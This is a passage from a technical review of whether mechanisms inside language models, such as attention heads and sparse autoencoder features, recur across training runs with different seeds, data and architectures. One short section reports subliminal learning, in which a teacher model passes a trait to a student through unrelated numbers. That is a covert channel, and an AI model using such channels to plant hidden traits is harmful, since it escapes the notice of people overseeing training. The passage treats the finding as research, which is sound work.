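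DataDecide is better for changing D. It has 25 datasets at each of 14 sizes, with three seeds for each combination. A seed sets both the starting weights and the data order. Models with the same size and seed start from the same weights whatever their dataset, so a researcher can change the dataset and keep θ_0. The extra seeds are less useful below a billion parameters, where Magnusson and colleagues stopped the second and third runs after a quarter of the planned training. At a billion parameters all three runs are complete. For some datasets, accuracy at that size varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, so a smaller gap between two datasets could be due to the seed alone.

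DataDecide also shows a weakness of changing one element at a time. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked the datasets using models with 150 million parameters, about 80% of the pairwise comparisons matched the results at one billion. Some of the mismatches are noise, but others may be real interactions, in which the better dataset depends on model size. So an effect of D measured at one size may not hold at another. Finding interactions requires a grid of runs in which both elements vary.

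### What a PolyPythias seed changes

PolyPythias is the obvious suite for the noun phrase heads, since it has nine further runs of Pythia-14M with a full set of checkpoints. Each of its ordinary seeds sets θ_0 and also shuffles the documents before packing, so the sequences themselves are new. This is why van der Wal and colleagues write of "batch composition" instead of data order.

Some later work overlooks this. *Start Making Sense(s)* says the Pythia-14M seeds were trained on an identical sequence of token batches. That is true of Pythia models of different sizes, but not of the seeds. EleutherAI publishes a separate index file for each seed, from 0 to 9, which van der Wal and colleagues provide so that others can reconstruct the order of the training text in each run. *Start Making Sense(s)* found that the head that attended most to disambiguating words was in layer 3 in about half the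 seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. It attributes the difference to random initialisation, but the different batches could equally be responsible.

To separate the two causes, EleutherAI released six more models with 160 million parameters. According to van der Wal and colleagues, three "data-seed" models differ from Pythia-160M only in data order, and three "weight-seed" models differ only in starting weights. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the weight-seed models did not actually use different initialisation seeds. Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI, a co-author, therefore trained two replacements with new starting weights. Paulo also trained a reproduction of Pythia-160M as a control, because the new training environment could itself have changed the results.

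The fault undermines at least one earlier comparison. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the released models to study how much different kinds of text contribute to learning at each stage. It suggests that these contributions are somewhat more sensitive to data order than to starting weights. But if the weight-seed models all used one initialisation seed, the study compared a new data order with little more than noise, and its result can't show which of the two matters more. Anyone using a multi-seed suite can check for this problem by comparing the step-0 files, which should differ if the starting weights do.

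With the replacements, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* could fill in the grid for one phenomenon, in which a teacher passes a trait to a student through unrelated numbers. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was, and the median increase in that probability among those students over their matched controls.

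| What teacher and student share (Pythia-160M) | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same weight file | 97% | 35.3 |
| θ_0 but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order but not θ_0 | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing θ_0 raised the first figure from 19% to 47%, while sharing data order made little difference. If the two effects added up, sharing both would give about 44%. The actual figure of 97% suggests an interaction, but the teacher and student in the top row, unlike those in the other rows, start from one trained file and so also share the training noise. A pair of separate runs with the same θ_0 and data order would show how much of the increase comes from sharing the noise.

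The pattern did not hold for OLMo models from DataDecide, where the researchers varied the corpus instead of the data order. 37% of students exceeded every control when the models shared only θ_0, 48% when they shared only the corpus, and 37% when they shared neither. How much starting weights matter relative to data can evidently depend on the model family and how much the data differ.

### Agreement between seeds

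van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two seeds of the same size give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the two models agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. With four equally popular options, p_e is 0.25. Two models that agree on 62.5% of the questions then have a κ of (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.5.

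In PolyPythias, κ between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that κ peaks early because all the models at first choose the same wrong answers, which fits the early convergence that Fehlauer and colleagues saw in next-token predictions. A run's agreement with its own final answers was also about 0.5 at step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, so by this measure a finished model resembles one trained from another seed about as much as it resembles its own checkpoint from that step.

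Other measures varied less. Accuracy was similar across seeds of the same model size, with two exceptions. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and topics, from the models' internal activity. The classifiers' success rose and levelled off at similar times in every seed. This is good evidence that the seeds come to hold the same sorts of information, though it doesn't show that the same mechanisms produce it.

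### The two outliers

The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. To find outliers, van der Wal and colleagues took the final accuracies on four benchmarks and looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Only these two were outliers, and they were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in training loss.

The weights of the two outlier runs showed signs of trouble before their scores did. For each checkpoint, van der Wal and colleagues calculated 14 summary statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorted the checkpoints into five states. The stable runs passed through the states in a single sequence, while the two outliers left one state early and later returned to earlier ones.

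This is of limited use as a warning, because reliably predicting final performance took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. State models fitted to the runs with 31, 70 and 160 million parameters could also explain nearly all the variation in final performance at 410 million. But that regression had only ten data points, and the two failed runs were far from the eight successful ones, so separating the two groups is enough to produce an excellent fit.

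Someone who picks three of the ten 410M runs at random has a 53% chance of including at least one of the outliers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* used seeds 0, 1 and 3, and found that seed 3 had a qualitatively different pattern from the others.

Whether to drop such runs depends on which models the claim is about. A claim about what the training recipe produces should cover them, because a failure rate of two runs in ten is a property of the recipe. A claim about models a developer would release can leave them out, because a developer would probably notice the spikes and restart. In either case, researchers should fix the exclusion rule before looking for the mechanism and report the result with and without the excluded runs. Otherwise they could discard a run because it lacks the heads they hoped to find.

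### The Pythia-14M correction

The original run, seed 0, was mislabeled at the two smallest sizes. Until February 27, 2026, the repository named Pythia-14M held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile, a version with repeated documents removed. EleutherAI then moved that model to a new name and replaced it with one trained on the standard Pile. Pythia Paths reports the same error and correction for Pythia-31M.

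The PolyPythias study measured agreement by comparing every other seed with seed 0. Seeds 1 to 9 were trained on the standard Pile, so it matters which version of seed 0 the study evaluated. Pythia Paths traced the archived July 2024 evaluations to exact versions of the models. For both 14M and 31M, that version is now part of the deduplicated model's history. EleutherAI's official list of the suite supports this, since it has the deduplicated models in place of seed 0 at those two sizes.

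Dataset and seed were therefore confounded at 14M and 31M. Each comparison there changed D as well as θ_0 and the batches:

seed 0: (A, θ_0, deduplicated Pile)

seed s: (A, θ_0′, standard Pile), for s from 1 to 9

Adding seeds would not average the error out, because all nine comparisons involve seed 0, the odd run. If the change of dataset lowered agreement, as seems likely, the published κ values at these sizes understate the agreement between true reruns. The effect on accuracy was probably modest, since seed 0 was not an outlier at either size. The three larger sizes are unaffected, so the overall finding of moderate agreement should still hold. A simple fix is to leave out seed 0 and compare seeds 1 to 9 with one another, which gives 36 pairs at each size.

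The error also affects studies that used the repository for other purposes. Fehlauer and colleagues avoided it because they compared seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and Trott avoided it because he used the nine added seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* took its main results for Pythia-14M from the default model, which was then the deduplicated one, and checked them on the nine seeds, so the check changed the dataset as well as the seed. The sharp improvement between steps 1,000 and 2,000 appeared in both, which makes this part of the finding more robust than it appeared at the time. Where results from the default model and the seeds differ, however, the dataset is a possible cause. The error does not affect the finding that the layer of the key heads varies among the nine seeds.

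Someone who found noun phrase heads in "Pythia-14M" in January 2026 should now describe them as heads in Pythia-14M-deduped. This may be easy to miss, because the page for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* still states that no version trained on the standard Pile exists. If the researcher saved a checksum and it matches a released file, that would settle which weights they used. A mismatch is less conclusive, because converting a file can change its checksum without changing the weights. Pythia Paths found two copies of one Pythia checkpoint whose checksums agreed in one file format and differed in another, which such a conversion could explain.

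### Separating architecture from starting weights

Most changes of architecture, like widening the layers, also change θ_0. Seed 3 of Pythia-14M and seed 3 of Pythia-70M share a label but not a starting point. Statisticians call this a nested design, because each draw of starting weights belongs to only one architecture. The score of run j with architecture i is then

score_ij = μ + a_i + s_ij

where μ is the overall average, a_i is the effect of the architecture and s_ij is the deviation of that particular run, due to its starting weights, batches and noise. Several runs per architecture are needed to tell a_i from s_ij. Suppose two runs of a small model score 0.60 and 0.70 on some measure of noun phrase tracking, and two runs of a larger model score 0.80 and 0.90. The averages differ by 0.20. With only one run of each, the apparent effect of size could have been anything from 0.10 to 0.30.

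Some changes to the architecture allow the same θ_0. Pythia-160M has a width of 768, divided among 12 heads of 64 units each. With 6 heads of 128 units, the weight matrices would have the same dimensions, so both versions could start from the same numbers. The numbers would be used differently, though, because each of the 6 heads would combine the weights of two of the original heads.

An architecture's effect can also depend on how one chooses the starting weights. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of network: simple layered networks, convolutional networks (designed for images), LSTMs (an older design for sequences) and transformers. They removed inessential components such as dropout and built 16 variations of each kind, with comparable ranges of depth, width and parameter count. They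 used both random starting weights and weights found by meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks to find a starting point from which it learns new ones well. With meta-learned starting weights, the differences in performance between architectures shrank substantially and sometimes disappeared.

The effect of architecture can therefore be separated from the effect of the initial parameters only for a stated way of choosing θ_0. "Transformers do better than LSTMs at this task" may be true when the starting weights are random but false when they are well chosen. This restriction matters little for most language models, because developers draw the starting weights at random by similar rules. It matters more for models that start from trained weights, such as fine-tuned ones, where much of what looks like an effect of architecture could come from the starting weights.

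### When only one run exists

Most frontier models are trained in full only once, and outsiders can't repeat the run. Trott accepts that generalisation is hard to study without released seeds, but argues that the question is no less important. Three kinds of comparison are still possible, though none replaces a second run.

The developer can branch the run by taking a late checkpoint, making several copies and training each on a different order of the remaining data. This takes far less compute than starting again. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested how much variation branching captures. They measured disagreement between models as the drop in loss when their predictions are pooled. If two models each have a loss of 3.00 and their pooled prediction has a loss of 2.95, the disagreement is 0.05. The more training the copies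 shared before branching, the less they disagreed, following a power law. A mechanism that differs between late branches is therefore fragile, but one that survives in all of them may still be absent from an independent run, as may a mechanism shared by fine-tuned versions of one base model.

Researchers can also study smaller models trained with the same recipe and several seeds. In the public families that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues examined, disagreement between seeds' predictions shrank with the number of parameters N roughly as N^(−γ), with γ between 0.118 and 0.200. A model ten times larger would thus have 24% to 37% less disagreement. If the trend held over a thousandfold increase, which is a long extrapolation, a quarter to nearly a half of the disagreement would remain. Nobody has shown that the variation in mechanisms shrinks at the same rate.

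Delphi suits this approach because its largest run, at 10^23 FLOPs, was done only once but shares a recipe with three runs that used different seeds and a tenth of the compute. *Meta Models* used the runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs to predict the final losses of the larger ones. The average error was 0.006 nats (the usual unit of loss) at 10^22 FLOPs and 0.032 at 10^23. Loss changes unusually smoothly with scale, so predictions about which heads a larger model contains would probably be much less accurate.

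The third option is to compare models of similar size from different releases, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations of Alibaba's models. Such pairs differ in data, training procedure and often architecture. If both models contain the mechanism, the finding has passed a demanding test. If only one does, the comparison can't show which difference is responsible. Outsiders can't examine the weights of closed models, so even these comparisons are mostly limited to the developer.

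## Matching attention heads across runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of the nine extra runs of Pythia-14M contain counterparts of the noun phrase heads [L4, H1] and [L4, H2]. Head numbers don't help, so the researcher can either describe the heads in terms that apply to any network and look in each run for heads that fit, or compare every head in one run with the heads in another and take the closest match. The second method doesn't require knowing what any of the heads does.

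### Five axes of correspondence

For the first approach, Trott proposes five ways that parts of two networks can correspond, which he calls axes. Each axis supports a different kind of claim.

| Axis | Form of the claim | How induction heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Heads that do X exist in all these instances | Present in models of many sizes |
| Position | Heads that do X are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Similar relative depth |
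| Development | Heads that do X appear after the same amount of training | Similar trajectories |
| Relations | Heads that do X are in the layer after heads that do Y | Always work with a previous-token head |
| Configuration | Heads that do X occupy the same region of weight space | Trott cites no evidence |

Relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers, so layer 3 of 6 and layer 12 of 24 are both at 0.5. Testing claims about development requires checkpoints, but claims about function, position and relations can be tested on the finished networks alone. The configurational axis is the hardest to use because many different weights give a head the same behaviour. Heads from two runs should therefore be compared by region only after correcting for these symmetries in the weights.

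Induction heads do well on four of the five axes, but the axes are not independent. To continue "the cat … the" with "cat", a network needs two steps. First, a previous-token head adds to "cat" the information that "the" came before it. Then, at the second "the", the induction head attends to "cat" because it has that information, and makes "cat" more likely to come next. Because the second step uses the result of the first, the induction head has to be in a later layer. Its relation to the previous-token head, and part of its position, therefore follow from its function and are not separate evidence that two networks are alike.

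Trott suggests two reasons why induction heads recur widely. Their function concerns sequences of tokens, which the model works on directly, and it clearly helps predict the next token. It may also extend from exact repetitions to more abstract ones. Noun phrase heads are less promising candidates because the noun phrase is a linguist's category, not a unit the model works on directly. A network could link "brown" to "fox" with a head that attends to the previous word, whatever it is.

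### Induction heads in four runs

Wang and colleagues studied a two-layer network that has three sister runs with different starting weights and batch orders. They reproduce the head labels from an earlier analysis of all four runs.

| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
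| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Every run has the circuit, but the head labels from run 1 don't identify the corresponding heads in the other runs. A few labels recur (runs 2 and 4 both have their current-token head at 0:6), but chance easily explains this. With eight heads in the layer and four runs, at least two runs would share a label 59% of the time by chance. The number of induction heads also varies, so "this model has two induction heads" is true of only half the runs. All four runs have previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, but this is the only possible arrangement in a two-layer network.

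*Structural Inference* (2025) provides better evidence, using a method that doesn't start with a definition of an induction head. The method measures how small changes to each head's weights affect the loss on particular tokens, compared with the loss overall, and then looks for groups of heads that respond alike. In all four runs, the second-largest pattern of variation picked out the heads of the induction circuit, including the current-token head. Wang and colleagues conclude that chance determines which head does what, while the architecture and data partly determine the overall organisation.

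Earlier work compared model sizes instead of seeds. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced the circuits for four simple language tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on the task. At most sizes, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. The heads that did a given job could change later in training, even though the algorithm stayed the same. A claim about a specific head, such as [L4, H1], therefore needs to specify the training step as well as the model.

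Tigges and colleagues had only one run at each size, and Pythia models of different sizes trained on the same batches in the same order. We therefore can't tell from their result whether induction heads appear at that point because of the particular text the models had just trained on. Testing this requires runs with different batches, which the Pythia seeds provide.

### When and where 1-back heads appear

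Trott used those seeds to study 1-back heads, his name for heads that attend to the previous token. He chose them because they are simple and useful enough that even small models should have them. If nothing about these heads carried over between seeds, more complicated mechanisms would be unlikely to carry over either.

He scored each head h on a sentence of n tokens by

R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

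where A_h(i, j) is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. If a head gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 of its attention to the previous token in a four-token sentence, its score is 0.7.

The sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. Trott ran them through nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), for 36 runs in all. He used 16 checkpoints from each run, most of them from the first 1,000 steps. For each checkpoint he recorded the highest score of any head, which gives one curve per run.

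The 36 curves were very similar. 1-back attention began to rise sharply around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs, with the step number as its only input, explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between two runs was 0.99 if they were the same size and 0.95 if they were not. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier and was steeper, and the peak was higher. Models of different sizes also resembled each other more when both were large.

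The heads' positions were much less consistent. In Pythia-14M the 1-back heads were usually in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, 1-back attention showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers and was lower on average in later layers. Trott also tried dividing a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, which gave much the same results for timing but not for position. He concludes that 1-back heads are systematic in when they appear but not in where.

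The correlations are slightly weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. A correlation compares only the shapes of two curves, so a run that peaks at 40% and one that peaks at 80% can still correlate perfectly. Taking the highest score at each checkpoint also hides any change in which head scores highest. The runs do still agree in timing, and this can't be due to a shared order of text because the seeds use different batches.

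However, the timing near step 1,000 is a finding about Pythia, and it could depend on other parts of the recipe. All 36 runs use the same batch size, so we can't tell whether 1-back heads need 1,000 updates or 2 billion tokens. The runs also raise the learning rate early in training on a similar schedule, which may affect the timing. In Wang and colleagues' network, which had a different recipe, the induction heads grew mostly between about steps 9,000 and 17,500.

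Timing is also a poor way to identify a particular head. In Pythia, induction heads, 1-back heads and heads that help with ambiguous words all develop within the first few thousand steps, so a head that appears at step 1,000 in a new run could be any of these.

### From attention patterns to causes

Trott measured where heads attend but did not test what they contribute to the output. He describes the attention pattern as necessary but not sufficient for a head to count as a 1-back head. A head could attend to the previous token every time and still pass on values that later layers hardly use.

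*Start Making Sense(s)* does include causal tests, on heads much like the invented noun phrase heads. It uses pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", where the word before "lamb" shows which meaning is intended. In the default Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from the noun to the word before it. Head 2 gave that word 76% of its attention on average, and head 1's attention to that word also increased as the model got better at telling the meanings apart.

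The researchers then changed the sentences. In "the friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 switched to "of". Head 2 had mostly attended to the previous word, which was always the informative one in the original sentences. When a verb settled the meaning instead, as in "He swung the bat", different heads attended to it, mostly in layer 6. This model had no general-purpose head for resolving ambiguity, but Pythia-410M had some heads that kept attending to the informative word through all these changes.

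To test whether the chosen heads had a causal effect, the researchers set their query and key weights to zero, so that the heads could no longer select tokens. They scored each model by how well its internal representations of the nouns predicted people's ratings of how related two uses of a word are. In Pythia-14M, disabling the chosen heads lowered the score more than disabling other heads in the same layer did, by about a fifth of the intact model's score. In Pythia-410M, disabling six chosen heads made a difference of less than 1% on average, and none in the layer with the best score. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24, so other heads in the larger model may perform the same function as the disabled ones.

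The researchers ran these causal tests only on the default models and measured only performance and attention for the nine Pythia-14M seeds. In those seeds, the most attentive head was in layer 3 or 4, the same two layers where Trott found his 1-back heads. The two studies may well have found the same heads, because the informative word in the original sentences is always the previous one. Inserting "sort of" into the sentences for all nine runs would show which runs have a head like head 1, and disabling those heads would show whether they matter. Both tests are needed to support a claim that noun phrase heads recur across runs.

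### The objection that function is enough

Trott considers the objection that function alone determines whether two runs share a mechanism. On this view, if a head in the second run does the same job as one in the first, the runs share that mechanism, regardless of which layer the head is in or when it appeared.

He largely agrees. He thinks function is probably the only axis on which a match is strictly required, and compares this to evolution, where different systems often achieve the same end in different ways. But he considers the other axes informative too. Two circuits may do the same thing but develop at different times, which is useful to know, especially if some other difference between the models explains the delay. Agreement on several axes also gives more confidence that the match is real.

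This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but whether two heads do "the same job" also depends on how one describes the job. Tigges and colleagues give an example from the task in which the model should name Mary as the person to whom John gave a drink. Copy suppression heads attend to earlier words that the model is already likely to repeat and make them less likely. In the circuit that earlier work found in GPT-2, these heads hurt performance by lowering the probability of "Mary", whereas in Pythia they help by lowering the probability of "John". The heads in the two models have the same function if it is described as "makes a repeated word less likely", but opposite functions if it is described as "helps to produce the right name".

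The relational axis makes the difference visible. The Pythia heads receive a signal in which both names are already likely, and they act on the one that has appeared more often. As when comparing whole algorithms, the researcher has to choose a level of detail before deciding whether two heads match.

### A stability score for heads

The second approach doesn't require a description of what a head does. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* scores how reliably each head in one run, called the anchor, has a close match in other runs of the same recipe. The calculation has four steps:

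1. Give the same prompt to the anchor and to another run. For a head in the anchor and a head in the same layer of the other run, write out the full table of how much attention each token gives to each token, and take the cosine similarity of the two tables.
2. Average the similarity over all the prompts.
3. Repeat this for every head in that layer of the other run, and keep the highest average.
4. Do the same for all the other runs, and average the results.

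In symbols, the stability of head i in anchor run m, with N runs in total, is

S_i = (1/(N−1)) · Σ_{n≠m} max_j s̄(i, j; n)

where s̄(i, j; n) is the average similarity between head i and head j of run n. Because the third step searches through all the heads in the layer, their order makes no difference.

In an invented example of how the score behaves, a layer has two heads, the only prompt is "the cat sat", and there are three kinds of head, each of which puts all its attention on one token.

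| Kind of head | "the" attends to | "cat" attends to | "sat" attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the | the | cat |
| First-token | the | the | the |
| Current-token | the | cat | sat |

When attention is all-or-nothing like this, the cosine similarity of two heads is the share of tokens at which their attention patterns match. The previous-token and first-token heads match at two of the three tokens, so their similarity is 0.67. The current-token head has a similarity of 0.33 with each of the others.

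Suppose the anchor has a previous-token head and a first-token head. The second run has the same two in the opposite order, and the third has a first-token head and a current-token head. The anchor's first-token head has a perfect match in both runs, so it scores 1. Its previous-token head scores 1 against the second run and 0.67 against the third, an average of 0.83. The average for the layer is 0.92.

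A stability of 0.83 is high for a layer in which one of the two other runs has no previous-token head. In the third run, both of the anchor's heads are matched to the same first-token head, which the method allows because it doesn't require one-to-one pairs. The score therefore doesn't mean that 83% of runs contain the head. It also has a floor, because the first token can attend only to itself, so all heads have the same attention pattern at that position.

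### Which heads are stable

The score's developers trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models. Twenty-four of them cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, two optimisers, and layers with or without the step that updates each token separately. They trained each of these 50 times with different seeds. The other two are 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2, one per optimiser, trained five times each. They compared the resulting 1,210 networks on 100 prompts.

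Heads in the first and last layers were the most stable, and those in the middle were the least. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the model.

Some of this instability could come from requiring matches to be in the same layer. A head that appears in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, as in Pythia-14M, would look unstable even if every run had one. The team therefore repeated the analysis and let heads match across layers. Scores rose slightly, but the middle layers were still the least stable. For most heads, the best match was still in the same layer, though for middle-layer heads it was often in a neighbouring layer.

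Heads in the early and late layers also resembled the other heads in their own layer, while middle-layer heads were the most distinctive. If all eight heads in a layer do much the same thing, any of them will match any head in the same layer of another run. High stability in layer 1 may therefore show only that its heads are interchangeable. The low score in layer 5 is also harder to interpret, since a distinctive head is less likely to match another by chance. A fairer test would measure whether a head resembles its best match in another run more than it resembles the other heads in its own layer.

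Stability also fell sharply when the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, most of all in the middle layers. The team attributes this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts. Part of the drop may be arithmetic, because heads necessarily agree on the first token, which is a fifth of a 5-token prompt but only a fiftieth of a 50-token one. In either case, scores from prompts of different lengths are not comparable.

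The residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token to which every layer adds its output, was more stable across runs than the heads. This suggests that runs can reach similar intermediate results with different heads. But the team measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine similarity of their attention, and a score of 0.9 may not mean the same degree of similarity on both scales.

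### Whether the unstable parts matter

The team tested whether unstable heads do anything important, because interpretability researchers could ignore them if they didn't. They switched off the anchor's heads one at a time, measured how much worse the model predicted text, and correlated the size of that decline with the heads' stability within each layer. In later layers the correlations tended to be negative, so the less stable heads were often the more important ones.

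This is weak evidence. The team describes the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and in many of the models each one is based on only eight heads. With eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level. It would be unwise to conclude from these results that the most important heads are the hardest to find again, or to assume that unstable heads are unimportant.

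By contrast, research on individual neurons has found few matches across runs. Neurons are the hidden units in the part of each layer that updates each token separately. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a counterpart that was consistently active on the same inputs. Gurnee and colleagues called these neurons universal and found that most had a clear interpretation.

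A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked such neurons through training and found that they appeared early and mostly stayed universal, especially in later layers. Silencing them changed the model's predictions considerably, whereas silencing all the non-universal neurons changed them very little. The neurons that recur across runs therefore seem to be the ones that matter. The findings for neurons and heads may both be true, since a model has far more neurons than heads and can spare most of its neurons. The neuron experiments also silenced whole groups at once, which gives a clearer signal than removing single heads.

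### Weight decay and two kinds of stability

The most practical result in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* is about the optimiser. Adam adjusts the size of each weight's step using the history of its gradients. AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. The team tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. In the 8-layer models, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.84 to almost zero, depending on the configuration.

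With AdamW, heads were clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the attention-only models. The gain was small in the shallower standard models. Accuracy in predicting text hardly changed. If this holds for larger models, developers could make their networks easier to compare with almost no loss of accuracy.

The 8-layer comparison of Adam and AdamW is more reliable than the 12-layer one. According to the training settings in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, the 12-layer AdamW models had twice the learning rate of the 12-layer Adam models, so weight decay was not the only difference between them. There were only five runs of each. The 8-layer models had the same learning rate with both optimisers, and there were 50 runs with each.

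Kwok and colleagues report in the main text of their study of tiny disturbances that weight decay makes training less stable, which seems to contradict this, but they measured something different. Their loss barrier compares the weights of two copies that started out almost the same, position by position. The head score compares attention patterns between runs that started from unrelated weights, and it ignores the order of the heads.

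Two networks can therefore be far apart on one measure and close on the other. Suppose a small disturbance sends two copies into different basins, but both develop a previous-token head in layer 2. The barrier between the copies is then high, but the head's stability is close to 1. Weight decay could raise barriers and still make heads more alike, for example if it favours simpler attention patterns that many sets of weights can produce.

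The evidence from Kwok and colleagues is also weaker than their main text suggests. They report in an appendix that weight decay makes training slightly more stable, particularly just after initialisation. They also did not compare Adam with AdamW. When they compared training settings for the image classifier, they added weight decay only to stochastic gradient descent and tested the Adam-type optimiser without it. The head experiments are the relevant evidence for whether a circuit will recur in a new run, but anyone planning to average the weights of two networks needs to know the barrier between them.

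## Matching learned features across runs

Attention heads are part of a network's architecture, so researchers looking for a particular head in another run at least know which parts to compare. Many interpretability claims are instead about features, such as a direction in a layer's activity that represents legal citations. To find features, researchers usually train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activity of the first. The SAE has its own random starting weights, so if a feature found in one run doesn't appear in another, the models may differ or only the SAEs may.

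### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single hidden units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE treats a layer's activity as the sum of a few directions drawn from a much larger set. For each token it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of numbers that the model's layer produces for the token. The encoder, W_enc, turns h into a much longer list z, in which σ sets most entries to zero. Each entry of z measures how strongly one feature (also called a latent) is active. The matching column of the decoder, W_dec, is that feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to rebuild h.

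Training reduces the squared error between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse. The older ReLU design adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty), while a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE with 8,192 features, at most 64 of them active at once, on a layer of Pythia-70M that produces 512 numbers per token.

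An SAE is therefore a model instance too. Its architecture is its type, width and sparsity. Its initial parameters are its starting weights, and its dataset is the model's activity on some text. That activity depends on the model's trained weights θ_T, so an SAE trained on a retrained model is a new instance even if the SAE's seed stays the same. The choice of text also matters. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs trained on different selections of text for two text-embedding models. Only 22% to 49% of features had a one-to-one match for one model, and 29% to 61% for the other.

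### Separating the model from the SAE

Two seeds can change, so there are four comparisons.

| | Same SAE seed | New SAE seed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Measures noise alone | Measures how much the SAE varies |
| New model seed | Changes the model and the SAE's data | Changes the model, the SAE's data and the SAE's starting weights |

The effect of retraining the model is the difference between the two comparisons in the right-hand column. Suppose 60% of features recur with a new SAE seed on the same model, and 45% recur when the model's seed changes too. Retraining the model then accounts for a further loss of 15 percentage points. A researcher who made only the second comparison might attribute the entire 55% loss to retraining the model.

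Using the same seed for every SAE can produce matching features by itself, so it doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers depended on the shared seed.

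### How to match two sets of features

The order of features in an SAE is as arbitrary as the order of heads in a layer, so researchers match features by comparing their directions. If two directions d_i and d_j each have length 1, their cosine similarity is d_i · d_j, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, a similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of two sets of features from Pythia-70M, no pair reached 0.7.

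One feature can be the closest match for several others. Suppose two SAEs have two features each, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

If each A feature is paired with its nearest neighbour, both are paired with B1 and both count as matched. One-to-one assignment instead selects the pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives 1.10, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.45. It therefore selects the second pairing, in which only A2 passes the threshold. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best pairing without trying them all.

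Paulo and Belrose use a stricter version. They run the assignment once on the encoder's weights and once on the decoder's, and count a feature as shared only if both assignments give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Switching between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching made little difference in their data.

### How many features recur on the same model

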